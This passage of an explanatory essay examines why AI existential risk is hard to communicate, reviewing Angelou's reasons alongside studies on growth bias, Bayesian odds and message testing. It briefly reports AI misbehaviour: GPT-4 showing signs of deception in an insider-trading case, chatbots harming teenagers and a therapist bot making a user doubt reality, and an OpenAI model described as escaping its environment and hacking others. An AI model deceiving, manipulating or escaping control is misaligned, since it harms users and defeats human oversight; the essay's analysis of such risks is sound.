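Angelou's last reason concerns the demarcation problem, the question of what separates science from everything else. Karl Popper's answer was falsifiability, meaning that some observation could show a scientific claim to be false. Angelou doesn't explain how this makes AI safety hard to discuss. Presumably the difficulty is that nobody can safely test a prediction of extinction, so a critic can call it unscientific, and philosophers have no agreed rule for deciding whether it is. Some of Field's respondents reacted this way. One saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events" in the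 assigned reading, while another thought that anyone with a scientific brain would know better than to extrapolate from a trend.

Philosophers have not solved the demarcation problem since 2022, but researchers can increasingly test parts of the argument. Häggström mentions much-discussed cases in which OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 showed signs of deception, including one about insider trading. He calls them isolated and relatively harmless. Transformer reports that critics of this kind of research compare it to studies of language in apes 50 years ago. They fear that a small group of like-minded researchers who expect AI to turn against people will read too much into its behaviour. The criticism is serious, but scientists can answer it with better experiments, without first agreeing on a definition of science.

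### Do machines need wisdom?

Some philosophers do take AI seriously but, in Angelou's view, work on the wrong thing. She complains about "conceptual, metalinguistic disputes", which are arguments about what words mean or should mean. Her examples include attempts to define wisdom and the claim that an AI can't behave ethically or be useful to people without practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for, roughly, the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation.

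In fairness to philosophers, she adds that some, such as Colin Allen, stressed in the late 2000s the need to teach machines morality. Allen and Wallach (2008), in *Moral Machines*, argued that robots would soon care for the elderly and choose military targets, and that programmers must therefore give them some ability to make moral decisions, even if full moral agency was a long way off. But Allen did not share Angelou's main worry. Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, was sceptical of the "Singularity", a predicted moment when machines suddenly surpass human intelligence. He objected, fairly by the standard above, that many believers simply assume that intelligence is a computational process.

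Allen may also be connected to the work that Angelou complains about. According to the Center for Philosophy of Science's *Machine Wisdom Workshop 2*, he helped organise the Pittsburgh workshop, where Angelou chaired a session called "Psychological Science of Wisdom". The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded his project to develop a framework for "defining and enhancing practical wisdom in human–machine interactions". The similar wording suggests she had this project in mind, but that is only an inference. If she did, her description was a little unfair, because the project also covered the judgement people need when they work with machines they only partly understand.

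The best argument for such work is that nobody can train or test a machine for wisdom without some idea of what wisdom is. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve. Some are rules of thumb, such as avoiding the worst outcome. Others, such as recognising one's own ignorance or seeking another point of view, help a person choose between conflicting rules. The team includes Bengio and Igor Grossmann, a psychologist who was an invited speaker at the Pittsburgh workshop.

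Johnson and colleagues argue that choosing goals for a powerful AI is this kind of problem, because people disagree about values, leave most of their assumptions unspoken and may hold values that their descendants will reject. They would therefore train AI systems to reason well about conflicting values instead of giving them a fixed set. A system might, for instance, avoid any action that risks harm according to one of several competing human norms, which would stop a paperclip maximiser early on. To measure progress, they suggest giving AI systems difficult social dilemmas and asking experts to score the reasoning as well as the answer.

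So the conceptual work can lead to something practical, but the argument has a gap. Johnson and colleagues note that people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good, and suggest that wise machines might too. The orthogonality thesis gives us reason to doubt this. A machine that is good at seeing other people's points of view could use that skill to manipulate them, and defining wisdom won't make it care about them.

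### AI ethics against AI safety

Angelou wants AI ethics to put existential risks first, but many people in the field think these risks already get too much attention. In 2023 the editors of Nature called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies to that editorial. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the complaints each side makes about the other, while stressing that the two camps are stereotypes. Critics of alignment research object that it puts probabilities on catastrophes without evidence. They also accuse it of diverting money and regulators from algorithms that already harm minorities, and suspect that elites worry about extinction because few other AI harms would reach them. Alignment researchers reply that these critics often use insults instead of arguments, and that attending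 only to present harms may be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. The two sides' values also tend to differ, with alignment researchers wanting to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while AI ethicists give priority to those who are worst off now. Angelou's ranking makes sense to someone who shares her view of the probabilities and at least some of her values, but she asks AI ethicists to accept her conclusion without first giving them a reason to change their minds.

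Carlini has a more promising suggestion. He treats extinction and present harms as points on a single spectrum, and would like both groups to convince everyone else that there is something to worry about before arguing with each other about how much to worry.

Researchers can test whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, depending on their group, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely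 these were within ten years and how large their impact would be, although only the third experiment included all three questions.

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose rather than fell, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

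One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the difference was tiny and in the other direction. Its participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

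These experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of risk, at least just after reading a few headlines. But AI ethicists mainly fear losing grants, regulators' time and newspaper space, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure. Häggström, who sympathizes with AI safety, cites a 2023 study by Grunewald that looked at several such measures. AI ethics appeared to gain attention and resources in the months after that spring's warnings about extinction. But ChatGPT had just made everything about AI more newsworthy, so AI ethics might have gained as much, or even more, without the warnings.

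## Which habits of thought make AI risk hard to believe?

The other five reasons in *Alignment is hard. Communicating that, might be harder* could apply to almost anyone. Angelou thinks people misjudge the pace of technology, dislike uncertainty and have heard too many prophecies of doom. She also thinks they resist what scientists take seriously and distrust the people who report on science. She gives each reason a sentence or two and cites no studies, but researchers have since tested some related ideas.

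### The pace of technology

According to Angelou, people don't live long enough to get a feel for how quickly technology changed in the past, so they find it hard to guess how quickly it will change next.

People also misjudge fast growth when they have the numbers in front of them, an error researchers call exponential growth bias. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period, as savings do with compound interest. According to *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (2019), people tend to treat this growth as linear, as if the quantity gained the same amount each period. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, call the evidence for the bias wide and robust, and connect the bias with slow reactions to pandemics and climate change.

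For example, suppose the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year (an invented figure). If it starts at 1 unit, it gains 1.5 units in the first year. Someone who adds another 1.5 every year will expect 8.5 units after five years, but multiplying by 2.5 every year gives about 98. The two methods agree after one year and differ only modestly after two (4 units against 6.25), so the mistake is easy to miss at first.

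A speaker can reduce the bias by describing growth as a doubling time instead of a rate. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found a much smaller bias in people who were given doubling times than in people who were given rates. Growth of 2.5-fold a year, for instance, means doubling about every nine months. Five years contain between six and seven such doublings, and most people can work out that six doublings multiply a quantity by 64.

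The strongest objection is that people can't learn from better arithmetic whether the growth will continue. Chip sales could slow if buyers run out of money or electricity, and 98 times as much computing power would not make AI 98 times as capable or as dangerous. Someone who understands compound growth may still doubt that AI will soon escape human control. The shortness of life also matters less than in 2022, because anyone who has used chatbots since then has seen AI improve a great deal in four years.

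### The discomfort of uncertainty

Angelou says people face practical, epistemic and moral uncertainty about AI, which roughly means they do not know what to do, what will happen or what matters most. She thinks they find this unpleasant and escape it by rationalising. For example, someone might feel better after deciding, without any new evidence, that the engineers are sure to sort everything out.

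People can also escape uncertainty by deciding that everyone is doomed. A small survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is consistent with this. In March 2026 Soares presented the case for extinction risk at Harvard and discussed it with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People also became more confident in their answers, especially if they had known little about the subject beforehand, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence. If a dislike of uncertainty influenced this audience, it seems to have led people to higher estimates of the risk.

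The survey is weak evidence about people other than its respondents. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no comparison group, and Soares both gave the talk and helped write up the results. Sixty-one percent of respondents did not change their estimate.

Accusing people of rationalising also doesn't show that they are wrong. A believer can accuse a sceptic of wishful thinking, and the sceptic can reply that believers enjoy the drama, but they would still have to discuss AI to find out who is right.

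### Every era has foretold catastrophe

People in most cultures and periods have told stories about a coming catastrophe, and Angelou points out that many also believed they were living in the most important century. She asks why our case should be different but does not answer the question.

Karnofsky claims that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity because of AI. He argues that we may develop AI systems that automate scientific and technological research. These systems could speed up invention, including the invention of better AI, and within decades bring about a world that most people would expect only in the very distant future. What people do before then could affect how things go for a very long time. Karnofsky does not claim that this is certain, and he uses "important" to cover both wonderful and terrible outcomes.

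To an outsider, this can sound like a familiar kind of prophecy. *Big bang, low bar* mentions a Washington Post article whose critics thought claims about existential risk from AI "sound closer to a religion than research".

Past false alarms are a good reason to start with a low probability, but they don't prove that the current alarm is false, because the evidence may be better this time. Under Bayes' rule, you account for that evidence by multiplying your starting odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

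Suppose, with invented numbers, that you start at odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 1%, because earlier prophecies failed. You then see evidence that is 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds become 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. You would still think the claim was probably false, but you could no longer dismiss it just because earlier prophets were wrong.

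A sceptic would mainly dispute the factor of 20. If the evidence is rapid progress in AI and warnings from leading scientists, the sceptic could say we should expect both even if the claim is false. Many impressive technologies have arrived without ending the world. Scientists also influence one another, so a hundred signatures on a statement may be little stronger evidence than the first few. If the evidence is only twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises from 1% to about 2%.

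People can also dispute the starting odds. A sceptic may think 1% is generous after so many failed predictions, while a believer may reply that few earlier prophets could point to a technology that was already improving in public. The record is also biased, because nobody could have survived to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Every such prediction we know of must therefore have failed so far, however great the danger was at the time. This doesn't excuse failed predictions of smaller disasters, which people would have lived to confirm.

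Even the sceptic's 2% would be alarming if the claim were about extinction, since few people would board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. To justify ignoring the subject, the sceptic needs a much lower estimate or a reason to think that nothing can be done.

### Distrust of science and of reporters

Angelou also sees a widespread reluctance, not limited to AI, to take seriously "what our best science takes seriously". She does not explain why people are reluctant. With climate change, people may reject a finding because accepting it would require sacrifices or because their political opponents believe it.

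This is hard to apply to AI because scientists have not reached a settled view for the public to reject. Field notes that prominent AI researchers hold dramatically different views about the risk. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or a similar loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which suggests that a minority gave much higher numbers. Members of the public are therefore right to say that experts disagree, but those who call the whole idea absurd go further than the typical researcher.

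Deferring to scientists can also mean worrying less. Before Soares spoke, the Harvard audience's median estimate was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. The comparison is rough, because the Harvard question assumed largely unimpeded AI development and the researchers had answered more than two years earlier.

Angelou's last reason is a crisis in science communication and journalism, which she thinks makes people sceptical of research communities. Presumably, people who have read about many supposed miracle cures stop believing scientists as well as reporters.

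However, distrust can also make people more worried about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 10,000 people in five Western countries, in which 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% thought they did. Poorer respondents were more worried about AI, and other research has found that poorer people tend to trust institutions less. None of these findings measure distrust of science reporters.

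Newspaper-style warnings can still raise people's estimates of AI's capacity for catastrophe. They did so in experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which used real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times.

### Which messages move people?

Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. He and his colleagues propose three psychological barriers to mobilising people with warnings of extinction. One is exponential growth bias, which they think makes people underestimate how fast AI could advance once it helps improve itself, so a detailed scenario of rapid progress feels unrealistic.

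Another barrier is the wish to avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their mortality defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing worldview, so a blunt warning may catch their attention and then provoke them to dismiss it. The remaining barrier is that people engage more easily with information they can relate to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films provide some images of one, but they encourage people to treat the danger as fiction.

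Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they infer all this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the barriers apply to AI.

On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages in a test of which ones people prefer. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

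The method is called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages chosen at random. The person picked the most compelling and the least compelling of the four. A message scores well if people often pick it as best and seldom as worst, and a score near zero means they picked it as best about as often as worst. Respondents cannot call everything important, as they can when they rate messages one at a time.

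Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk did worst. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, pulled down the mental health score. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

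These results don't clearly support the explanation based on fear of death. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they ranked above existential risk. And when focus groups talked about children, they repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. The lack of personal reference points explains the ranking better, since most people have a job or know a child.

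The test has other limits. It ranks messages only against each other, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. It measures what people say would move them, which may differ from what does. Three short messages also can't represent every way of talking about extinction. The people who ran the test favour public mobilisation and had already argued that extinction was a poor theme for it, though anyone can try to repeat their published result.

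### Experiments with other results

A British trial also found that extinction moved people least, but its result for jobs was different. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, describes how Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may explain why crowds turn out to oppose a local data centre but not superintelligence.

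Other experiments are more encouraging for people who want to talk about extinction, because they test whether a warning changes anyone's mind at all. A message that does worse than five others can still work better than no message. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans, in which some read one of three articles about existential risk and a control group read none. All three articles increased support for regulating AI. The most fearful one raised people's sense of danger the most, but a more hopeful one increased support for regulation more.

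Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether they worried more about humans losing control, the change someone like Angelou would most want to see.

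People may also find a future danger easier to grasp and care about if they can picture it happening to someone. In the experiment behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was about an identifiable person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was set in the future and was the only invented one. The others were based on real news reports.

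### Should existential risk come first?

The Seismic Foundation's test measured what might get the public to sign a petition, not how much effort each risk deserves. Its results are evidence against assuming that the most important risk is also the best one to mention first, but they don't refute Angelou's view that existential risks deserve more effort than other risks.

Campaigners could begin with familiar harms and work up to extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends this order after focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. The message that worked in all the groups began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed environment and hacked others, before turning to future catastrophes. The OpenAI example gives listeners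 a real event that connects the current problems to the future ones.

Angelou's worry about biased algorithms also applies to this approach. People who first hear about AI risk through the harm chatbots do to children may conclude that this harm is the whole problem. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over it will lead to safety testing and independent audits, which could also help prevent a catastrophe. But they concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.
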